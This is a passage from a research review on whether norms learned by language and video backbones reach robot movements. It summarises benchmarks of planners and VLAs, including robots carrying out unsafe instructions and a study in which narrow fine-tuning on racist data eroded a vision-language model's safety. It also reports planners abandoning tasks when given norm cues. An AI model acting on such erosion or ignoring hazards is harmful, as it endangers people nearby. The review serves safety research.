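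Bad norms come with the backbone too. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues gave language models decisions that a robot among people would face, such as what facial expression to show someone, how close to stand, and whom to rescue. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as European or able-bodied. Some accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid.

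The tests used written prompts, so they don't show what a moving robot would do. But it is fairly clear that the prejudice came from text, because the models weren't trained on robot demonstrations or human video, and developers are unlikely to have intended to teach it in post-training. Web text records how people treat each other, including whom they avoid, and a model can learn that descriptive norm as readily as the injunctive norm against it. A developer who relies on the backbone to judge polite distance may therefore also get a robot that tends to stand further from some people than from others.

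### Planners that reach the goal and break the norm

If backbones have learned so many norms, a planner that starts from one should often follow them unprompted. Zhao and colleagues built *NormAct* to check this. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel where others are queueing, and finding a drink at a friend's house. In every scene the planner can reach its goal politely or rudely. It receives an instruction that states the goal but not the norm, a first-person view, and a copy of that view in which each object has a number. It then builds a plan from 18 ready-made actions, including taking an object, knocking on a door, speaking to someone and waiting.

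The team tested three planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across 1,650 trials, the planners reached the goal in 67.4%, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in only 20.3%. In 779 trials, nearly half, a planner reached the goal but broke the norm.

Hints, called cues, improved the planners' compliance considerably. A category cue, which names only a broad kind of norm, raised compliance about half as much as a specific cue, which states the rule. The planners that improved with the category cue must already have known the rule, or something close to it.

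The averages combine very different results across tasks. When another person stood near an object the planner needed, the planner spoke to them first in 38% of trials without a cue, 90% with the category cue and 97% with the rule. Planners never washed a used dish after eating unless the cue stated the rule, and with the rule they did so 42.7% of the time. In the queueing task, compliance rose from 9.3% without a cue to 35.3% with the category cue, but was only 32.0% with an explicit instruction not to cut in. Planners that cut in despite this instruction had been given the norm, so their failure must have another cause. They may have misjudged where the queue ended, which the task required them to find.

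The task most similar to the mug on the desk is the one involving a drink. Planners left their friend's things alone in 56.0% of trials without a cue and in all of them with the specific cue. But a plan counts as compliant if it never picks anything up, so doing nothing would also pass. The share of plans that both left the things alone and asked the friend for a drink rose from 34.0% to only 59.3%. In another task, finding someone to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific cue raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of plans that also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some planners evidently responded to the rule by giving up on the task.

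The types of error changed similarly. GPT-4o mini sorted the failures into four categories. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without a cue to 12.5% with the specific cue, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. One of the researchers checked 120 of the labels and agreed with 80.8% of them, but could see GPT-4o mini's choices while checking. The direction of the changes is probably right, though the exact figures may not be.

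### Whether a description helps a planner see or gives it a hint

Zhao and colleagues then kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and tried three more kinds of cue: the written description of the scene (the evidence cue), five norms retrieved from NormBank's collection of more than 150,000, and the text NormPredictor generated after viewing the scene.

| Cue | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
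| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Evidence | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Generated by NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

They conclude that finding the relevant visual evidence is harder for the planner than accessing general norms. On this reading, Gemini 3 Pro has access to the norm of staying out of other people's bedrooms but doesn't apply it to the open door in the picture until words point to the door.

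The comparison between the evidence cue and the retrieved norms is uneven, however, because a person who knew the right answer selected the facts, while a program selected the norms by searching for the task, the visible objects and the location. Nobody checked whether the five norms it found were relevant to the scene. If most were irrelevant, the result doesn't show how useful a relevant norm would be. The specific cue is a fairer comparison because a person chose its rule. It raised compliance to 70.4%, slightly more than the evidence cue did, so well-chosen facts and a well-chosen rule help about equally.

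An experiment with real video shows that retrieval can work. In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five worked examples from situations resembling the one in the question, and its score on their test of norms rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the improvement came from the examples' relevance rather than from seeing the answer format. These examples were whole cases with answers, so they were richer than NormBank's entries, but the results suggest that the search may account for much of the poor result in *NormAct*.

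The evidence cue has a different weakness. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a planner that reads about a marked crossing near its destination may infer that the prompt's writer wants it to use the crossing. For private rooms, the cue also includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. *NormAct* also suggests that mentioning norms can make a planner cautious regardless of what is in the scene. When the researchers hid the picture from NormPredictor, leaving it to guess a norm from the goal alone, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes, up from 21.6% with no cue, but reached the goal in only 31.6%, down from 77.6%.

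Hinting can't easily explain the whole effect. The category cue is a much more open hint that someone cares about conduct, yet it raised compliance only to 43.5%, compared with 67.1% for the evidence cue. The particular facts in the evidence cue must have contributed something, though possibly by making the hint more precise.

A cleaner test would use descriptions by people who don't know which norm is being tested. Researchers could also compare relevant facts with equally detailed irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the bedroom door. If both kinds of description made the planner more polite, hinting would be the likely cause. If only the relevant facts did, the planner had probably failed to notice them in the picture. A third version could change the fact but keep the emphasis, for instance by describing the bedroom as the planner's own. A planner that still stayed outside would be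 responding to the emphasis.

Gemini 3 Pro very likely already knows most of the norms in the test, because even if the evidence cue works as a hint, it mostly leaves the rule unstated and the planner has to supply it. It's much less clear that the planner fails to apply those norms without the cue because it overlooks the facts. It may register the open bedroom door and treat the instruction to find the ball as permission to go in. Developers train models to carry out instructions, which could teach a planner to put the stated goal ahead of everything left unsaid. The results don't show whether the planner is doing this or failing to notice the facts.

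### Where models go wrong on real video

Tests on footage of real people seem at first to contradict the idea that noticing is the weak point. Rezaei and colleagues took clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, and wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the person wearing the camera should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and helping conflicts with keeping one's own footing. The model has to choose the best of five actions and the best justification. The top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers examined models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception.

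*EGONORMIA* and *NormAct* classify errors differently, though. In *EGONORMIA*, a perception error means getting the scene wrong, for example by mistaking an object. A model that sees the mud but doesn't grasp that it makes one kind of help unwise has made a reasoning error. *NormAct* also has a separate category for misidentified objects and people, and its most common error without a cue was failing to recognise the norm. Both studies therefore suggest that the models usually see well enough but go wrong in judging whether what they see matters. These errors include failures of noticing, as this report uses the word, but in *EGONORMIA* they also include failures to weigh one norm against another, which is partly a matter of knowing.

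Evidence cues helped models in *NormAct*, but written descriptions lowered their scores on *EGONORMIA*. GPT-4o scored 39.8% on *EGONORMIA* with the video and 21.0% with a detailed description instead, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 45.3% to 30.7%. The model that wrote these descriptions had no particular reason to include the decisive detail, and the descriptions replaced the pictures, whereas the cues in *NormAct* were added to them. Putting a scene into words doesn't seem to help unless someone picks out the right facts, which the planner needs to do alone.

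The low scores aren't a good measure of how many norms the models lack. To make sure that the scene mattered, Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without the video, but this also removed many of the cases in which a norm learned from text is enough. Some of the official answers are also debatable. Li and colleagues, who built *NoRA* partly in response, found that human reviewers often disagreed with the official answers, mainly because those answers gave too little weight to immediate safety and coordination. For example, the official answer for a clip of someone mowing a lawn is to rake up the clippings, although the mowing isn't finished.

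*NoRA* tests models with open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. A model watches about five seconds of first-person video and must propose reasonable next actions, each with the visible facts and the reasons that support it. People annotated 190 of the 1,420 clips, and a language model annotated the rest. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the twelve models tested, at 0.385 out of 1. Most models did best at listing relevant facts and worst at finding the right actions. Qwen3-VL-30B, for instance, scored 0.403 on facts and 0.283 on actions. In one clip, a badminton player holds the shuttlecock out to someone standing nearby, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B proposes serving it over the net. The model identified the game and what players usually do with a shuttlecock, but missed what this player was doing.

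In a small trial, three people each proposed one action for the same 30 clips, and their answers matched the reference actions with an average score of 0.257. This shows that a sensible person can score badly on *NoRA* by choosing a reasonable action that the annotators hadn't listed. The twelve models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on a similar measure when asked simply what they would do next. The two groups worked under different conditions, so the difference doesn't show that models behave better than people. The test is more useful for comparing models, or one model's strengths and weaknesses, than for judging how far any of them is from human conduct.

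Robots sometimes have to act well when nobody has given them a task. In *VisualActBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 1,074 short videos to 29 VLMs and checked whether the actions the models proposed matched 3,733 written by people, such as tidying a cluttered room. GPT-4o came first with an F1 score of 36.7 out of 100, which penalises both missed and superfluous actions. Typical failures included vague proposals such as observing the scene. The models are now old and, as with *NoRA*, the results are hard to interpret without a human score.

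*VisualActBench* reports that further training on preferences between answers raised the score of InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, from 33.7 to 40.7, higher than GPT-4o's. If post-training can change how readily a model turns a scene into a suitable action, then a robot's attentiveness may depend as much on its backbone's post-training as on the text used in pretraining. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gain was smaller for a 4-billion-parameter version of the model, from 24.3 to 26.5, and the training wasn't aimed at norms.

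The models in all these tests answer in words or choose from ready-made actions, which makes good conduct easier than it would be for a robot arm. In *NormAct*, a model can ask a friend for a drink with a single action that always works, and it can wait with one command. A VLA like RT-2 can't ask, and it can show restraint only by moving its hand differently. The planner results support the view that language backbones know many norms but often fail to apply them without help. They can't show whether a norm that appears in the plan also changes the robot's movement.

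## How much of the backbone's norms reach the robot's movements

A planner that writes out its steps lets an observer check whether a norm got into the plan. Most VLAs have no readable plan and turn the camera image and the instruction directly into movements. What the backbone has learned about other people's mugs can therefore affect the arm only through internal activity that the action head uses. The backbone has to respond differently to a colleague's mug than to a shared one, and the action head has to turn that difference into a different movement. Robot training can interfere with both the backbone's response and the action head's use of it.

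Most of this training is imitation. The policy predicts the next movements from a demonstration's image and instruction, and training adjusts the weights to bring that prediction closer to what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrators picked up every mug the instruction named, the right prediction is the same whether or not the mug has an owner, so training doesn't teach the action head to take ownership into account. A norm about ownership may therefore remain in the backbone without affecting the arm. Training can also damage the backbone, because a change that improves the predicted movements may overwrite something the backbone had learned.

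Encoding movements can also lose information. Many VLAs output movements as tokens, and developers usually design the code only to reproduce the robot's positions accurately. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how well a classifier could recover the instruction's verb from the motion alone in 27,271 episodes of real robot data. All three common coding schemes they tested lost some information about the verb, and stronger compression generally lost more. When they trained a code that also had to preserve what the instruction described, average task success in a simulator rose from 42.7% to 71.9%. They studied verbs such as "push" and "sweep" rather than norms, but many norms also concern the manner of a movement, such as slowing down near someone's hand, so a code that loses information about verbs may well lose information about those norms too.

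### What a pretrained backbone adds to skill

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues turned their nine VLMs, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, into robot policies in the same way. Each VLM received one camera image, the instruction and one extra learned token, and a small network converted the VLM's output for that token into the next few movements. The added token and network made up less than 1% of the parameters. The team withheld the robot's joint positions so that a policy couldn't learn its movements from them. They used the same training settings for every backbone within each of three simulators, Calvin, SimplerEnv and Libero.

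Pretraining clearly helped, since policies of the same design that started from random weights collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv. The drop that Lin and colleagues found on tabletop tasks was similar on their two other sets of tasks, ranging across all three from 26 to 29 percentage points with a small action head and from 22 to 23 with a larger one.

A VLM's general ability predicted the robot's performance much less reliably. On Calvin, where the robot attempts chains of five tasks, VLMs that scored higher on general questions about pictures made better policies. Zhang and colleagues found no such relation on SimplerEnv or Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, completed the fewest tasks on Calvin, averaging 3.1 out of 5 against 4.1 for the best, but had the highest success rate on SimplerEnv, at 60.4%. The comparison is limited because the team had to estimate the general ability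 of Kosmos-2 and two other models from different tests. Each policy also made only 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, so small differences there mean little.

Teaching the VLM skills that seem useful for a robot did not help much either. Zhang and colleagues gave VLMs extra training on tasks such as pointing at a location or judging distances, and none of the resulting policies beat the one built on the original model. Training on one dataset of questions about robot movements raised the VLM's score on that dataset's test by 60% but did not produce a better policy. Lin and colleagues had better results with such training, but the gains depended on the tasks. Their best combination taught the VLM to locate named objects and understand first-person views, and raised success on simulated humanoid tasks from 49.5% to 51.5%. Adding robot demonstrations from another source before the final training raised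 success to 55.2%.

Both studies measured only task completion, so they don't show whether the backbone affects how considerately a robot acts. A pretrained VLM may help a robot because it recognises objects better, understands the instruction, or has weights that are easier to train further. But since a VLM's general ability was only weakly linked to the robot's success, a developer can't infer from a VLM's good answers about pictures that a robot built on it will act on the knowledge behind those answers.

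### What different training methods preserve

Developers can limit how much later training changes a backbone. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to them. If W is one of the backbone's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W + λ (α/r) BA

where A and B are much smaller matrices that training adjusts, r is their rank, which limits how complex the correction can be, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The factor λ is normally 1. Lin and colleagues varied it after teaching a VLM to locate objects. Success on a set of tabletop tasks was 92.4% with no correction (λ = 0), 95.6% with the normal one and 92.7% with twice the normal one, so pushing the backbone further in a useful direction eventually cancelled the benefit.

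They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and checked how well each VLM still answered general questions about pictures. The success rates are averages over two sets of robot tasks and two kinds of action head.

| Extra training of the VLM | Score on the skill taught (0–10) | Change in general ability (points) | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.4% |
| Locating objects, LoRA | 5.6 | +0.2 | 73.2% |
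| Locating objects, full fine-tuning | 6.8 | −18.2 | 68.8% |
| First-person views, LoRA | 5.1 | −1.1 | 72.6% |
| First-person views, full fine-tuning | 7.2 | −18.9 | 67.8% |

Full fine-tuning taught the new skill better but lowered the VLM's general ability by about 18 points. The success rate of robots built on these VLMs fell by only about 3 points. A team that tracks only the success rate could therefore miss a large loss of knowledge, which might include norms. However, none of these tests covered norms, and Lin and colleagues ran them before the final robot training, which could change the backbone again. The figures show what LoRA preserves only up to the start of that training.

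Freezing the backbone keeps it intact but makes the robot much less skilled. When Lin and colleagues froze the whole VLM and trained only a small action head, the robot almost never succeeded. With a larger head, its success rate on the tabletop tasks was 43.8%, compared with 91.8% when the backbone could change. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, freezing the vision encoder alone cut one policy's average on Calvin from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, whereas freezing the vectors that represent words made hardly any difference.

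To find out why, they first trained a VLM to predict coded movements from photographs of real robots, then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder could change during the first stage, but only to 28.0% when it could not. The visual features a VLM uses to answer questions apparently lack something needed to control an arm. This matters for norms because the policy also depends on the vision encoder to detect details such as the jacket on the chair and the steam from the coffee. Training that makes the encoder better at guiding a gripper might make it worse at detecting such details, though neither study measured this.

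π0.7 blocks gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, to keep the action head's errors from altering the backbone. A 2025 paper by Driess and others calls this method knowledge insulation, and Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method can also produce better policies. Unlike a frozen backbone, an insulated one can still change through its other training, and its norms may change too.

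Even a small correction to a model's weights can do a lot of damage if the training data are bad. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They asked the trained model unrelated questions about ordinary pictures, three times each, and counted only the most harmful answer to each question. Another model rated the answers' harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7 after training. On written questions without pictures, the trained model scored only 41.2.

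The difference between pictures and text was even greater with the smallest correction Gulati and Raval tried (rank 8). The model scored 1.2 on written questions, about as low as before training, but 39.1 on questions with pictures. The paper also reports 39.1 for a different experiment, in which only 10% of the examples were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If the pattern is right, a developer who checks a robot's backbone with written questions could miss damage that appears when the model is shown a scene. But Gulati and Raval chose the examples to be harmful and measured answers in words, so their results don't show that ordinary robot demonstrations, which have no racist content, weaken a backbone's norms.

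None of these methods trains the action head to use the norms they protect. Even if the backbone is perfectly preserved, the head may not use those norms, because what it uses from the backbone depends on the demonstrations.

### Policies that hardly need the instruction

Policies seem to use their input selectively. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B without instructions, so it had to work out what to do from the camera image alone. It succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions.

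This is possible because people usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in one setting. If every scene with an open drawer and a can goes with the instruction to put the can in the drawer, the picture already gives the task away. Lian and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. For a movement a, an image v and an instruction ℓ,

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

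The first factor, p(a | v), is how common the movement is in scenes like this one. The fraction shows how much the instruction changes that. When the image makes the instruction almost certain, the fraction is close to 1, so the policy does whatever usually happened in such scenes.

The shortcut fails when one scene allows several tasks. On the part of the Libero benchmark where the same bowls, stove and drawer appear with different instructions, success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. On the three parts where each scene has a single task, the policy without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. The shortcut also failed in unfamiliar surroundings. After training on real robot recordings, the policy without instructions fitted its data fairly well but almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different.

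Lian and colleagues trained a separate policy that never received instructions, so their results show that success on many benchmarks doesn't require understanding the instruction. They don't show that ordinary policies ignore their instructions. A policy that relies on images could still get norms from its language backbone, because the images pass through the backbone too. A person would also learn that somebody is using the mug by looking at the desk, not from the word "mug".

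However, a policy can ignore a mug's owner in the same way if demonstrators took mugs from both occupied and empty desks. Lian and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy so that its internal plan for a movement contains information about the instruction, which raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. This would help little with the mug, because the instruction doesn't state the norm.

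In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined the internal activity of two trained policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 (a vision-language-action model, unlike GR00T 2). They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tabletop tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a more general term ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. For each version, they recorded the activity in the layers of the action head. They then copied a layer's activity from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters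 for the movement.

Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, so their action heads use language. The policies reacted much less to synonyms and general terms, which is reasonable, but they also reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. If the action head hardly distinguishes an absent object from a synonym, it may not distinguish "Anna's mug" from "the mug" either. This is a guess, since the study included no such phrases.

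No robot moved in this experiment, and Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. A large effect therefore shows that a word influenced the predicted movement, but not that the influence was appropriate. The quick approximation they used to cover all the layers was also less dependable for π0.5, where its correlation with direct copying was 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7. They regard their results as consistent with a March 2026 study by Grant and others, which concluded that VLAs trained further on a narrow set of tasks rely almost entirely on vision.

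### Safe and unsafe versions of the same task

*HazardArena* uses paired scenes to test more directly whether knowledge about right and wrong affects movement. Chen and colleagues wrote 51 dangerous scenarios covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal, privacy and property hazards. Each is built from a movement template, such as inserting or pouring, and has a safe twin that differs only in the objects and the corresponding words in the instruction. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray or, in the unsafe version, on a stove.

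For the main experiment, they chose ten pairs and trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all safe. They then ran each policy about 150 times on each version, safe and unsafe, of every task. The last column below also includes runs that only reached the critical point just before the harm, for instance with a fork at the opening of a socket. The averages cover all ten tasks, and those for OpenVLA-OFT and NORA combine the published results for the individual tasks.

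| Policy | Finished the safe task | Finished the unsafe task | Finished or nearly finished the unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

All four policies carried out the dangerous version of a task nearly as often as the harmless one. The most skilled policy, π0, was also the most dangerous, and many of its failures came from clumsiness at the last moment. In the socket task, it reached the critical point in 80% of unsafe runs and 78% of safe ones. The clearest exception was putting an egg in a microwave, where all four policies finished the unsafe version much less often than the safe one. There, π0 reached the critical point in 11% of unsafe runs and 35% of safe ones. This difference could reflect knowledge in the backbone about eggs in microwaves, or the policies may have had trouble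 handling an egg.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real robot arm, using a soft doll as the baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette. Over 100 trials for each instruction, π0 finished 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Throwing valuables in the bin was the task most like taking someone's mug, because it harms somebody's property. π0 succeeded in 41% of those trials, against 42% for the safe version.

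The test is harder than the situation at the desk in one way, because the instruction asks outright for the dangerous act. The robot has to disobey to pass, it can't object in words, and every demonstration it learned from ended with the instruction carried out. But the test is also easier in another way, because a fork in a socket is a more obvious problem than a mug that belongs to someone.

The team then added program-generated demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, begins to move towards the objects and returns to its resting position before reaching the critical point. Mixing these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations lowered π0's success on unsafe tasks in simulation from 0.33 to 0.04, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 0.36. The share of unsafe runs that reached the critical point fell from 61% to 6%. On the real arm, success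 on unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on safe tasks was 47.4%.

The robot didn't become overcautious in general, so such a policy is clearly capable of refusing. It is less clear what π0 learned. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in cases where the two versions look and sound alike, such as handing something to a baby, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy partly learned to match surface patterns. For example, it could have learned to turn back when it sees a socket without understanding why putting a fork in one is dangerous.

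### When the arm acts against what the backbone knows

In *HazardArena*, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements can suppress or bypass what a VLM has learned about danger. They support this with a separate test in which Qwen3-VL-32B was given the image and the instruction and had to judge whether the robot's next step could cause harm. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. But Qwen3-VL-32B is far larger than the four policies and was not the backbone of any of them, so their own backbones may have learned less about danger.

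The judge caught only 24% of the hazards from the image alone, compared with 92% from the text alone, so much of its success came from reading about objects such as a fork and a power strip. It also missed every property hazard and approved of throwing valuables away. The question mentioned only harm, so the judge may well have known that one shouldn't throw away a ring but not counted this as harm. A robot with this judge's knowledge could avoid electrical hazards and still throw away people's belongings.

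A policy might put the fork in the socket for several reasons. Its backbone may never have learned about the danger, or may have failed to recognise it in the image. Robot training may have erased the knowledge, or the action head may not use it. To tell these apart, a team could show each backbone the same scenes before and after robot training and ask whether the action is dangerous. If the backbone answers correctly both times and the robot still goes ahead, the backbone's knowledge evidently isn't controlling the arm. This test requires a backbone that can still answer in words after robot training, which π0.7's training on web questions and text might allow but many policies' training would not.

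Even then, one couldn't say that the robot had learned a bad norm from its demonstrations, because the safe demonstrations contained no dangerous choices. They taught the robot to carry out the instruction, and it went on to carry out instructions that nobody had demonstrated. The demonstrations therefore set the robot's conduct in one sense, although no norm about danger reached its movements from any source. Either way, the backbone's ability to state the rule is not enough reason to credit it with the robot's conduct.

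Some of the backbone's knowledge probably reached the arm. The policies could often find the right objects for dangerous instructions that were missing from their robot training on these tasks, much as RT-2 could act on requests it had seen no demonstration of. Knowing what a stove is helps a robot do what the demonstrations taught it, so imitation training reinforces the use of that knowledge. But because the demonstrations were safe, the robot never got closer to matching them by knowing that a power bank doesn't belong on a stove. This may be the main reason facts about objects carry over to movement more easily than norms do.

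The refusal demonstrations don't show where π0's restraint came from either. They were necessary, since π0 rarely held back without them. But π0 may have learned from them so readily because its backbone already treated sockets and hot stoves as similar kinds of danger. One could check by leaving all electrical hazards out of the refusal demonstrations and then testing the robot on sockets. If it still held back, it would have to be relying on something more general than the scenes in its training. Repeating the experiment with a backbone that had learned nothing about danger from text would show whether that came from the text.

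### Whether reasoning in words would help

Defenders of the language backbone can reasonably reply that the policies in *HazardArena* are small and move without reasoning in words. A larger system could first write that the mug seems to belong to someone and that the robot should ask, then use those sentences to choose its movement. The norm would then reach the action head as text, much like an instruction, rather than as a faint difference in internal activity. Wulff and Cangelosi's results suggest that action heads do respond to some changes in wording, particularly changes that concern the direction of a movement.

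The written sentence would still have to change the robot's movement. An action head learns to respond to text from examples that pair different text with different movements. If "this mug is someone else's" never preceded a pause in the demonstrations, the robot may write the sentence and take the mug anyway. Demonstrations in which such reasoning leads the robot to stop or ask would teach it to act on the sentence, but its good conduct would then again come partly from the demonstrations.

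The available comparisons of such systems mostly concern skill. Zhang and colleagues included published results for ThinkAct, a VLA trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting. It succeeded 43.8% of the time on SimplerEnv, slightly less often than their plain policy built on the same backbone (46.8%). On Libero it succeeded 70.9% of the time, against 45.0% for the plain policy, but it also received the positions of the robot's joints as input, which the plain policy did not. These results are weak evidence of how much reasoning helps with tasks, and they don't measure norms.

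In the same study, the policy built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did no better on Calvin or SimplerEnv than the one built on the 2-billion-parameter version. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B gained more from extra LoRA training than Qwen3-VL-2B did, which offers some support for stronger backbones. A larger backbone might still preserve norms better than these success rates suggest.

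Chen and colleagues propose using their paired scenes to test VLAs that reason before they act. Such a test should also alter the robot's written reasoning. After a robot at the occupied desk writes that the mug belongs to a colleague, researchers could replace that sentence with "Anyone can use the mug" without changing the image. If the robot had been about to stop but now picks up the mug, the sentence was controlling the arm. If it does the same thing with either sentence, something else determines its behavior.

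## Where text enters video world models

A robot built on a video predictor might learn a norm from video, without having to transfer it from a language model to the arm. Its backbone learned how scenes develop by predicting footage, so if people in that footage ask before they take a mug, the robot might predict the asking and then carry it out. But these robots still take instructions in words, and most of their footage comes with written descriptions. NVIDIA praises video backbones for having learned how scenes change "under language conditioning". Whether such a robot avoids depending on a language backbone is therefore a question of how it uses the text.

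### From an instruction to a movement in DreamZero

DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a still image. According to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and can reconstruct them) compresses the camera frames. A text encoder turns the instruction into vectors, and a small state encoder does the same for the robot's joint positions. The main network uses all of this to produce the coming frames, still compressed, together with the robot's movements.

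It works in chunks of 1.6 seconds, each with 48 movement steps. The network starts with random noise in place of the future frames and movements, then removes the noise in several steps to produce a forecast and a movement. After the robot has moved, real camera frames replace the forecast ones, so forecast errors don't accumulate.

To train the network, the developers mix recorded frames z₁ and movements a₁ with random noise z₀ and a₀:

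z(t) = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀ and a(t) = t a₁ + (1 − t) a₀

At t = 0 there is only noise, and at t = 1 only the recording. The network has to predict the direction that leads from the noise back to the recording. The method is called flow matching, and its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = E [ (1/K) Σₖ w(tₖ) ‖ uθ([zₖ(tₖ), aₖ(tₖ)]; Cₖ, c, qₖ, tₖ) − vₖ ‖² ]

- θ stands for the weights that training adjusts, and uθ for the network's prediction.
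- zₖ(tₖ) and aₖ(tₖ) are the noisy frames and movements of chunk k.
- Cₖ holds the clean frames and movements of the earlier chunks.
- c is the instruction, as vectors from the text encoder.
- qₖ is the state of the robot's joints.
- tₖ is the noise level of the chunk, and w(tₖ) a weight that the developers fix in advance for each level.
- vₖ = [z₁, a₁] − [z₀, a₀] is the correct direction for that chunk.
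- K is the number of chunks, and E the average over training examples and noise levels.

Text enters this formula only as c, and it matters only as far as it helps the network predict the footage. The loss is smallest when the prediction matches the recording, and no term marks the recorded conduct as good or bad.

DreamZero's developers freeze the text encoder during robot training, so it keeps whatever it learned from text. But the encoder receives only the instruction, not the camera image, so its vectors for "fetch the mug" are identical whether the mug is on a colleague's desk or on a shelf of shared cups. If DreamZero treated the two mugs differently, that would have to come from the main network's processing of the frames. In a VLA, by contrast, the language model itself processes the image. DreamZero also has a frozen image encoder, which adds some influence from captions if it was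 trained to match pictures to words, as many are.

The main network may be more likely than a VLM to detect the jacket on the chair, because an autoencoder has to keep enough detail to redraw the picture. Some detail is still lost, since the autoencoder in Wan2.1 compresses each frame by a factor of 8 in height and width and the sequence of frames by a factor of 4, according to NVIDIA. DreamZero's visual memory also lasts only about 6.6 seconds, so if the colleague put the mug down and left the room ten seconds ago, the robot has no record of it.

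### Whether the forecast controls the arm

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* splits DreamZero's task into two factors. With o for the future frames, a for the movements, h for the frames so far, and c and q as before,

p(o, a | h, c, q) = p(o | h, c, q) × p(a | h, o, q)

The first factor is the forecast, and the second gives the movements that would produce it. The instruction c appears only in the first, because once the hand's future position is known, the instruction isn't needed to work out the motor commands. In this factorization, words influence the arm only by changing the forecast. But the actual model is a single network with access to c throughout, so words could also affect the movements directly.

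DreamZero's developers observed that the robot's movements closely matched its forecasts. Most failures began with a bad forecast, which the robot then carried out faithfully. This is encouraging for norms, since a robot that forecast itself pausing at the desk would probably pause. The four VLAs in *HazardArena* gave no comparable reason for confidence that a backbone's knowledge would guide the arm's movements.

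Not every WAM uses its forecast when it runs. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model that could choose movements either from the current frame alone or after generating the future video. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds and tabletops, it succeeded 48.4% of the time without the video and 57.0% with it. Since the weights were the same both times, the forecast affected the movements. Developers have a reason to skip the forecast, because doing so makes a robot faster. The arm then can't follow any considerate behavior the forecast would have shown, though forecasting during training may still have influenced the weights it uses.

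Another feature of DreamZero could weaken norms that the network has learned from scenes. The system uses classifier-free guidance, a common technique in image and video generation that runs the network once with the instruction and once without, then exaggerates the difference. In its usual form,

u = u(no text) + s [u(c) − u(no text)]

where s is greater than 1. Suppose people in the training footage mostly leave mugs on occupied desks alone. The run without text would reflect that habit, and the instruction to fetch the mug would push the forecast away from it. Guidance pushes further in the same direction. It makes the robot more obedient to the words, which is why developers use it, and possibly less responsive to whatever the scene suggests about manners.

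### Captions and filters on the training video

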